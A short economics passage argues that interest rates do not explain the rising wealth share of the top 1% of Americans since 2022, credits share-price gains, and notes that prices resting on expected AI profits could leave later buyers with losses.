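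Interest rates cannot explain why the top's share of wealth has risen since 2022. Real yields have risen sharply, which on this theory should have reduced that share. The richest 1% held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), which attributes the rise mainly to three years of share-price gains. By November 2026 the latest figure was 32.5%, the highest since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

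Everyone who holds the shares has gained where those share prices reflect profits that companies are already earning. When prices instead reflect profits that investors only expect from AI, sellers already have their money, but their buyers will take the loss if the profits never arrive.
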